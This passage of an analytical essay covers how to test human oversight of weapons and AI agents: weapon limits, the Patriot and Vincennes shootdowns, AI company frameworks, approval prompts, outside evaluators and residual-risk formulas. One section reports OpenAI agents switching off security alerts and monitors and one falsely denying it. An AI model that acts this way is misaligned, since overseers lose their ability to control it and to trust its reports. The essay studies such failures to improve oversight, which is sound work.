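Alongside the phrase about context, the UN expert group's draft listed limits that states should place on what types of target a weapon may attack, for how long, over what area and how many times. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and Schiff's bill adds a designated set of targets.

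These limits work because a commander's judgment about a place goes out of date. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks in a valley that is free of civilians when it takes off. Civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, averaging three an hour. The chance that none will enter is about 61 percent during a ten-minute attack and well under 1 percent during a two-hour one. If the commander wants to be 95 percent sure that none will enter, the attack can last only about a minute. In a smaller part of the valley, where one vehicle an hour passes through on average, it could last about three minutes.

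The calculation turns "context" into the traffic, which officers can observe, and the 95 percent, which they must choose. It also shows how one limit can make up for another. A commander who needs a longer attack can choose a smaller or emptier area, or keep an operator on watch who can call off the drone when a vehicle appears.

A limit on the number of attacks reduces the harm a mistake can do, though it doesn't make the mistake less likely. If a swarm of 50 drones has confused buses with troop carriers, a limit of two attacks before someone checks the results will stop it after two. The type of target matters because some are easier to recognize than others. A radar station can be identified by its signals, but a pickup truck carrying a machine gun may be hard to tell from one carrying a family.

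The draft lets states choose the numbers, so two armies could set very different limits and both comply. But once an army has written down its limits for a particular attack, an investigator can compare them with what the weapon did.

By September 2026, negotiators had dropped "context-appropriate" from the phrase about human judgment. The change may matter little if states still have to set limits, because the limits translate the context into an order that a soldier can follow.

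Losing the passage on predictable and explainable effects, whose deletion Human Rights Watch regretted, may matter more for testing, because predictability is fairly easy to measure. Testers could ask a commander to write down what a drone will attack in each of 100 simulated missions and then count the correct predictions. A commander who gets only 60 right doesn't understand the weapon well enough to judge where to send it, whatever limits the order contains.

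### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show what these approaches would have caught. On 23 March, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases, the system had mistaken the aircraft for an incoming missile.

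In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and believed the missile was coming for them. They had the authority not to fire but lacked most of what they needed to use it well. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the aircraft around them. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

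The Defense Science Board's 2005 summary of its Patriot study compared about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties with the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If the system had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a hypothetical rate, it would have produced about four false alerts alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile alerts would then have been for friendly aircraft, so a crew could be wrong to trust even a very accurate system. The board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

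Today's senior review would probably not have covered the Patriot, because it is a supervised weapon that defends bases and troops against missiles. The directive's general requirements would still have applied, including realistic testing and training in the system's limitations. Under the Coons and Reed bill, even those requirements might not have applied. The exemptions rest on the assumption that a weapon is less dangerous when it fires only in defense and only at objects, but in 2003 the Patriot shot down aircraft with people inside.

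Limits on area and duration would not have saved the Tornado, since it flew into airspace that the battery had good reason to defend. A limit on target types might have, if it was precise enough. The battery was nominally firing only at missiles, but according to the British inquiry, its criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered the many kinds found around the world, when they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. A reviewer who read only the words "anti-radiation missiles" would have approved the limit, but flying friendly aircraft past the radar on their normal routes home might have revealed the mistake.

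A trial with planted errors would have tested the crews directly. Instructors could have mixed false missile tracks into exercises, at a realistic rate and without warning, and measured how often the crews held fire on them. They would have needed real missile tracks too, to catch crews that held fire on everything.

A near miss occurred between the two fatal accidents. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and damaged it with a missile. A register like the one in Kelly's bill would have recorded both this event and the Tornado accident, but that could have helped the Navy pilot only if somebody had changed the crews' procedures within about a week.

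However, more human control is not always the remedy. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis defense system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain made the decision with a trained staff around him, after the crew had radioed several warnings. Some of his officers reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship like an attacking fighter. The Navy's investigation found that the Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing. The people reading that data reached the wrong conclusion during a gunfight with Iranian boats. The ship would have passed a review that checked only whether the captain could exercise judgment.

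## What AI companies commit to on human oversight

Companies that build advanced AI models write many of their own standards for human oversight and usually decide for themselves whether they have met those standards. Their commitments appear in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Rules for model behavior state how the model should act, including toward people who want to correct it or switch it off.

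### What the documents promise

The frameworks contain open-ended standards much like "appropriate". OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind said the reviews under its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework show how it has reduced risks to "manageable levels". An outsider could establish a breach if either company released such a model without any review. If the company did review the model, showing that the safeguards were insufficient would be much harder, because neither phrase sets a numerical threshold.

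Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is more concrete about the danger it calls loss of control. Under it, Microsoft checks whether a model could undermine human control so badly that people can no longer "reliably" direct, modify or shut it down. Engineers can test part of this by ordering a model to stop mid-task. If it stops in all 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, and Microsoft would have to decide whether that counts as reliable. The model might also behave differently outside the test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior.

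Even a threshold that a company sets in advance can be hard to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined what Anthropic had written about the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR couldn't say definitively whether they had, even though it had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other internal data.

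The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks this problem is general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, so talk of "auditing" them is premature. Companies do report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the benchmarks.

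Rules for model behavior are easier to test. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not undermine "appropriate" human mechanisms for overseeing AI. The September 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec requires models that work autonomously to stay within an agreed scope and stop at a defined point unless someone renews their authority.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had earlier promised to build systems that are subordinate and controllable,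 according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*.

| Promise | Kind of test | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk before release | Process | A release with no recorded decision about safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: a review shows that risks are "manageable" | Process | A release with no review |
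| Microsoft: the company checks its most advanced models for signs of loss of control | Process | A release with no check |
| Anthropic: Claude doesn't undermine "appropriate" oversight | Behavior of the model | Claude switches off a monitor without permission |
| OpenAI: an agent stops at the agreed point | Behavior of the model | An agent carries on without new authority |
| Microsoft's draft: a model accepts shutdown and doesn't work around rules | Behavior of the model | A model keeps working after a stop order, or finishes a forbidden task by another route |

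The rules for a model's behavior, like the control measures in the UN's draft on weapons, could all be met without anyone paying attention.

### Approval prompts and permission modes

For most people who use AI agents, the amount of oversight depends less on these documents than on a software setting called the permission mode. It determines which actions trigger an approval prompt, a message that describes the agent's proposed action and pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses it.

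Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can set it to approve every action automatically. Many agents also have intermediate modes, which automatically approve actions that seem low-risk, such as reading a file, and ask before riskier ones, such as deleting a database. Users can therefore choose how much autonomy the same product has and change it several times in a day.

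Approving low-risk actions automatically makes sense if it saves the user's attention for the actions that matter, but the actions have to be sorted first. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would do damage. The software approves 900 as low-risk, including 5 of the damaging ones. Even a perfectly careful user can then stop at most 15 of the 20. To find out how good the sorting is, the developer could have experts examine a random sample of the automatically approved actions.

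An inspector could learn some of this without running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the program that runs the model as an agent. This would take little effort and be safer than running an unfamiliar agent. As a design test, it could show whether the software contains an approval step, but not how many users have turned that step off.

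### How people use the settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides unusually detailed evidence of what users do. It analyzes Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies built on Claude.

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users (a turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping). The rise in automatic approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people stop paying attention as they get used to the agent.

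Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which in effect moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

This is plausible, but the same figures fit other explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings also push new users toward approving each action, whether or not they would have chosen to work that way.

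More importantly, an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that only 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32 percent applies equally to experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3 turns out of 100. The study doesn't report how many turns contained a mistake that deserved an interruption, so readers can't calculate what share of those mistakes users caught.

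Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic counts these pauses as a kind of oversight. They can help, since a user doesn't have to notice a problem that the agent has already raised. But as with the Utah prescription software, a mistake made with high confidence doesn't prompt a question.

In agents that other companies built, a human was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on the most complex, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic says this is partly because approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows. But people might be needed most on the tasks where they are least involved, if more complex tasks are also riskier, as they probably are in security work.

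Of all 998,481 actions in the sample, 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. An inspector would want to know how many of those 8,000 a person had approved, but the two overall percentages don't provide that number. Claude also classified the actions, and in checks it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a human in the loop is probably lower than 73 percent.

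Anthropic argues that requiring humans to approve every action an agent takes would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively.

The criticism of requiring approval for every step is persuasive, and fits what happened to the radiologists and drivers who trusted a machine that was usually right. The proposed alternative is harder to accept as it stands, because "in a position to" intervene is another open-ended standard, and a user who has stepped away from the screen might meet it. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. Its figures would support the argument better if they showed that experienced users' projects suffered less damage than those of people who approved every step.

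Programming may also be easier to oversee than some other work. Anthropic notes that users can run a program to see whether it works. Checking a legal opinion, however, may take as much expertise as writing it, so a law firm's staff may not supervise an agent as well as programmers do.

### What a high approval rate shows

If users click "allow" on 950 of 1,000 prompts, that approval rate alone doesn't show whether they are careless, just as a record of no refusals doesn't show whether an approver is careless. The approval rate is still a tempting indicator because companies can easily measure it.

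To find out, someone has to know how many of the 1,000 actions were harmful. Suppose 60 were. The users refused 50 actions, so the approval rate is 95 percent regardless of which ones they refused. If all 50 were harmful, the users caught 83 percent of the harmful actions. If all 50 were harmless, they caught none and also hindered the agent.

The approval rate also changes when the developer changes what triggers a prompt. If 900 of the 1,000 prompts were for trivial actions that users always approve, and the developer stopped asking about those, users would see 100 prompts and refuse 50. The approval rate would fall from 95 percent to 50 percent, even though users were no more careful than before. A company could therefore make its oversight look much stricter by removing prompts for trivial actions, or much more relaxed by adding them.

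A high approval rate is still a useful warning. If users approve nearly everything within a second, including commands that take ten seconds to read, they can't be reading those commands. A developer could also compare approval rates for actions of different risk. If users approve deletions as often as file reads, they probably aren't distinguishing between them, unless the agent proposes only sensible deletions.

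An approval prompt is also weak because the user often depends on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Two incidents at OpenAI show how that account can be wrong.

### When an instruction becomes permission

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents doing internal programming work had weakened the monitoring meant to catch them misbehaving. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

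On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, which OpenAI discovered three days later, an agent removed a monitor from a program it was moving, to make the program match an example. It then falsely told the user it had not done so.

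OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task. It said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet and was developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

The explanation helps a lot in predicting what the agents will do next, but much less in deciding whether they had permission. If a bank manager asks a clerk not to phone customers after eight in the evening, that doesn't permit her to disconnect the fraud alarm on the grounds that it makes phone calls. The request limits how she may contact customers but gives her no authority over the alarm, and the manager may not have had that authority to give.

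An instruction to do a task is also different from an instruction to change how people oversee it. A company could make this explicit by forbidding agents to change any monitoring unless a named person on the security team has approved that particular change. An inspector could then check every change against the list of approvals. Any change without a matching approval would be a breach, whether the agent was overeager or trying to hide something. Under a looser rule, such as "don't undermine appropriate oversight", somebody could argue that an alert wasn't appropriate during a search in which the agent had to keep quiet.

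Even if the programmer had the time, authority and intention to protect the monitor, the agent's false denial could have led them to accept the work. Overseers therefore need a source of information that the agent doesn't write, such as an automatic list of everything it changed.

OpenAI had also seen several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A company that counts alerts could mistake this for good behavior, because an unmonitored agent triggers no alerts. The number of alerts means little unless the company also records what share of its agents' work the monitors covered.

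The public knows about these incidents because OpenAI chose to publish them. In 2026, several companies began letting outsiders look for such problems.

### What outsiders can check

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, whose job would include reporting incidents and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for his company on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

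Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic has given six METR staff company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its risk assessment team has. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

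Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports under these terms, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

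The right to publish has clearly improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, each of which could redact non-public information about itself or withdraw partway through. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an agreement that predated the company's October announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

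Readers can't always check the conclusions that an outside assessor has the right to publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. This is much better than publishing nothing, but the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR said had several plausible interpretations.

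On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. METR will look for misbehavior, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

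Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce can report what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

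| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to the company's own risk team | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to use what employees say |
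| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, over which Transluce has editorial control | Nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so these terms fall short of what Altman pledged in September. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but welcomes the assessments and the choice of assessors. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the scope of its pilot, and the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If so, an inconclusive report would not be evidence of safety.

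Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed the social ties and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company staff.

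These are good reasons not to rely on METR alone. But Gyges's argument is mostly about whether METR can stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, whereas METR's role is to investigate and tell people what it finds. It has already published a conclusion, about the early warning threshold, that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. A regulator with legal powers could use such findings. Without one, much depends on whether customers, investors or the company's own staff react to them.

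Most of the assessors' questions concern the models and the automated monitors rather than the people who oversee them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes somewhat further, proposing that companies report how well they oversee their AI agents' actions, how much AI research is done by AI, and how they use their computing power. Outside evaluators would monitor these measurements, so the public would at least have a figure for oversight that a company couldn't quietly stop collecting.

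### A limit on capability, measured by perplexity

In late November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would determine when companies should stop making their models more capable. Companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

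A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the *N* actual tokens in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (with *n* = *N*), its loss and perplexity are:

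loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. If that probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. He also published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers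 it to computing power. Developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing, so a limit on computing alone would gradually become less effective.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

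The most serious is that pretraining loss doesn't include what a model learns afterward, through reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with a general capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
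| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed that no model's loss could fall below 0.89 until they had better safeguards, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit, while o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability index, would have complied. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the same index.

Kaplan also objects that a company could alter how it trains the model or formats the test to change the number. Companies currently measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's figure is falling but not the figures themselves. A shared test, run by an outside body on text that no company had seen, would partly fix this. It would not address Kaplan's remaining objection that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

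Perplexity, like the minutes a bank clerk spends on each file, is a proxy. It is precise, easy to measure and related to what people care about, but it can become unreliable once someone has a reason to game it. A rough limit may still be better than none, since every available measure of capability has flaws. Kaplan would combine measures of models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

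In OpenAI's proposal, the condition for moving past a limit is harder to define than the limit itself. A company could use perplexity to determine when it had to stop, but not whether its safeguards had become adequate or its staff now understood the model well enough to continue. Somebody would still have to define that milestone, for example by requiring monitors to catch 99 of every 100 planted attempts to evade them. Kaplan's measure of how well models evade monitoring comes closest to testing this. Without something like it, companies would have to decide when to resume based on a vague word like "adequate", even if the limit were a precise number.

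## What evidence shows that oversight is enough

Words like "adequate" and "appropriate" become testable once somebody states how much harm may remain after the overseer has done their part. Oversight is sufficient if the residual risk stays below that limit, or if it is no higher than under an alternative, such as an unaided human or the machine alone. An arrangement can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose a bank tolerates three wrongly frozen accounts in every 10,000 cases. If its software and clerks together produce two, they meet the limit. But if the clerks produced only one before the bank bought the software, the new arrangement is worse than unaided clerks.

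### The errors that get through

Residual risk depends on how often the machine errs (*e*), the share of its errors that the overseer notices (*d*, the detection rate), and the chance that she stops a noticed error in time (*s*). She stops a share *d* × *s* of the errors and the rest get through, so the residual risk *r* is:

*r* = *e*(1 − *d* × *s*)

Suppose an AI system makes one error per 1,000 outputs. If its overseer notices 80 percent of the errors and stops 90 percent of those she notices, she stops 72 percent of all errors. The residual risk is 0.28 errors per 1,000 outputs.

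Because *d* and *s* multiply, a gain in one can't fully make up for a weakness in the other. If this overseer noticed every error, she would still stop only nine in ten, and the residual risk would be 0.1 in 1,000. A company that wanted 0.05 in 1,000 would have to give her more time or authority, because training her to spot errors could not lower the risk that far.

The value of *s* also depends on whether the overseer acts on what she notices. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings in only 21 percent of cases where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right. Some may have had no reason to revise because their own rating was already sound. Still,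 a test that only records whether overseers notice a problem can't measure *s*.

The formula also averages over errors that differ in seriousness. Suppose nine in ten of a payment agent's errors are misspelled names and the tenth is a payment to a thief. An overseer who catches every misspelling but misses every payment to a thief has a detection rate of 90 percent. Errors can also harm some groups of people more than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. Testers should therefore calculate the residual risk separately for each serious kind of error and for each group it might harm.

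### When an overseer makes results worse

Overseers also cause harm when they override a machine that was right. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides, and *h* the harm from one such override, relative to the harm from one error that gets through. The residual risk becomes:

*r* = *e*(1 − *d* × *s*) + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*

The overseer makes results worse than the machine alone when (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h* is greater than *e* × *d* × *s*.

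The overseer in the example prevents 0.72 errors per 1,000 outputs. If a wrongful override does as much harm as an error (*h* = 1), she does more harm than good once she overrides more than about 0.72 in every 1,000 correct outputs. If it does a tenth as much harm, as when a supplier gets paid a day late, the limit rises to about 7 in 1,000. At that level of harm, overriding 10 in 1,000 would bring the total risk to about 1.28 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the machine alone. For the bank, *h* might be well above one, because refusing a sound freeze can let a thief empty the account.

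This condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. If the machine's error rate fell to one in 10,000 and the overseer still caught the same share of errors, she could make only a tenth as many wrongful overrides without making the results worse overall. An overseer who improved the results of last year's model might therefore worsen the results of this year's.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people judging whether statements were deceptive were right only 76 percent of the time, even though they had seen the predictions of a model that was right 90 percent of the time. In every 100 judgments, they must have overturned between 14 and 24 of the model's 90 correct ones, depending on how many of its ten errors they corrected. Most people are poor at detecting lies, so this task was an unusually bad one for human oversight.

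### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most widely used summary of the evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did the same task. It uses Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores, so that researchers can compare experiments with different scoring.

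On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The average team would therefore pass a standard that compared it with an unaided person but fail one that compared it with the better of the person and the AI.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, with these results:

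| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

With the hotel reviews, people wrongly overrode the AI in four more cases per 100 than they corrected it. With the birds, they corrected it in 17 more cases per 100 than they wrongly overrode it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

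In more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the form of oversight many standards describe. But an AI that is wrong in 27 percent of cases is very different from one that is wrong in 1 case out of 1,000.

Results might also differ with newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples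 of the agents' work, but the result closely matches the earlier one and comes from an almost entirely different set of studies.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as in the MASAI trial, where software decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. They treat this finding as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

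In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models. People alone got 55.5 percent right. The weaker model got 39 percent right by itself but raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points, and the stronger one raised them by about 24. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

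Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to 1,621 people, some of whom had received an AI's advice and explanations but could not question it. On every item that the AI got wrong, the people with advice did worse than the people working alone. An approver looking at a finished proposal is more like someone who receives advice but cannot question the AI. Letting overseers question the system might help them, but its answers can also mislead, as when the OpenAI agent falsely denied removing a monitor.

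A standard of "no worse than the comparator" also needs a margin. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports no significant difference in performance between physicians with AI and the AI alone. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the physicians' odds of success could have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high. A small enough study will almost always fail to find a significant difference. Testers should decide beforehand how much worse a result they would accept, as the MASAI researchers did, and require the whole confidence interval to stay within that margin.

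### How to measure the detection rate

Records of ordinary work leave out the errors that nobody notices. Testers can measure *d* by planting known errors (seeded errors) among real cases, simulating the work, or re-examining past cases.

| Method | Main advantage | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Overseers work as usual, and testers know how many errors there are | Errors may look artificial or be too easy |
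| Simulation | Testers can include errors too dangerous to plant in real work | Overseers know that they are in a test |
| Audit of past cases | The errors are real | Auditors may miss the same errors, or judge with hindsight |

Airport security is the established example of seeding. Many countries require threat image projection, a system that adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener flags the bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that European Union rules lead many airports to send screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate for more training. These screeners must pass a test on reading X-ray images before they can return to the job.

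This system has the main parts of a test of human judgment: a quantity to measure, a threshold and a consequence for failing. It can also estimate wrongful overrides well, because real threats are so rare that nearly every ordinary bag a screener flags is a false alarm.

At one European airport, the hit rate was 88 percent. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's projected images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they found that 34 percent looked unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. If screeners had caught every unrealistic threat, their hit rate on the rest would have been about 82 percent. The problem was much more common with loose items in a tray (65 percent) than with bags (8 percent), so airports could start by improving the tray images.

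Testers also have to plant errors that are about as large as the ones the machine really makes. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29 percent of planted errors that were two points off the correct rating and 55 percent of those that were four points off.

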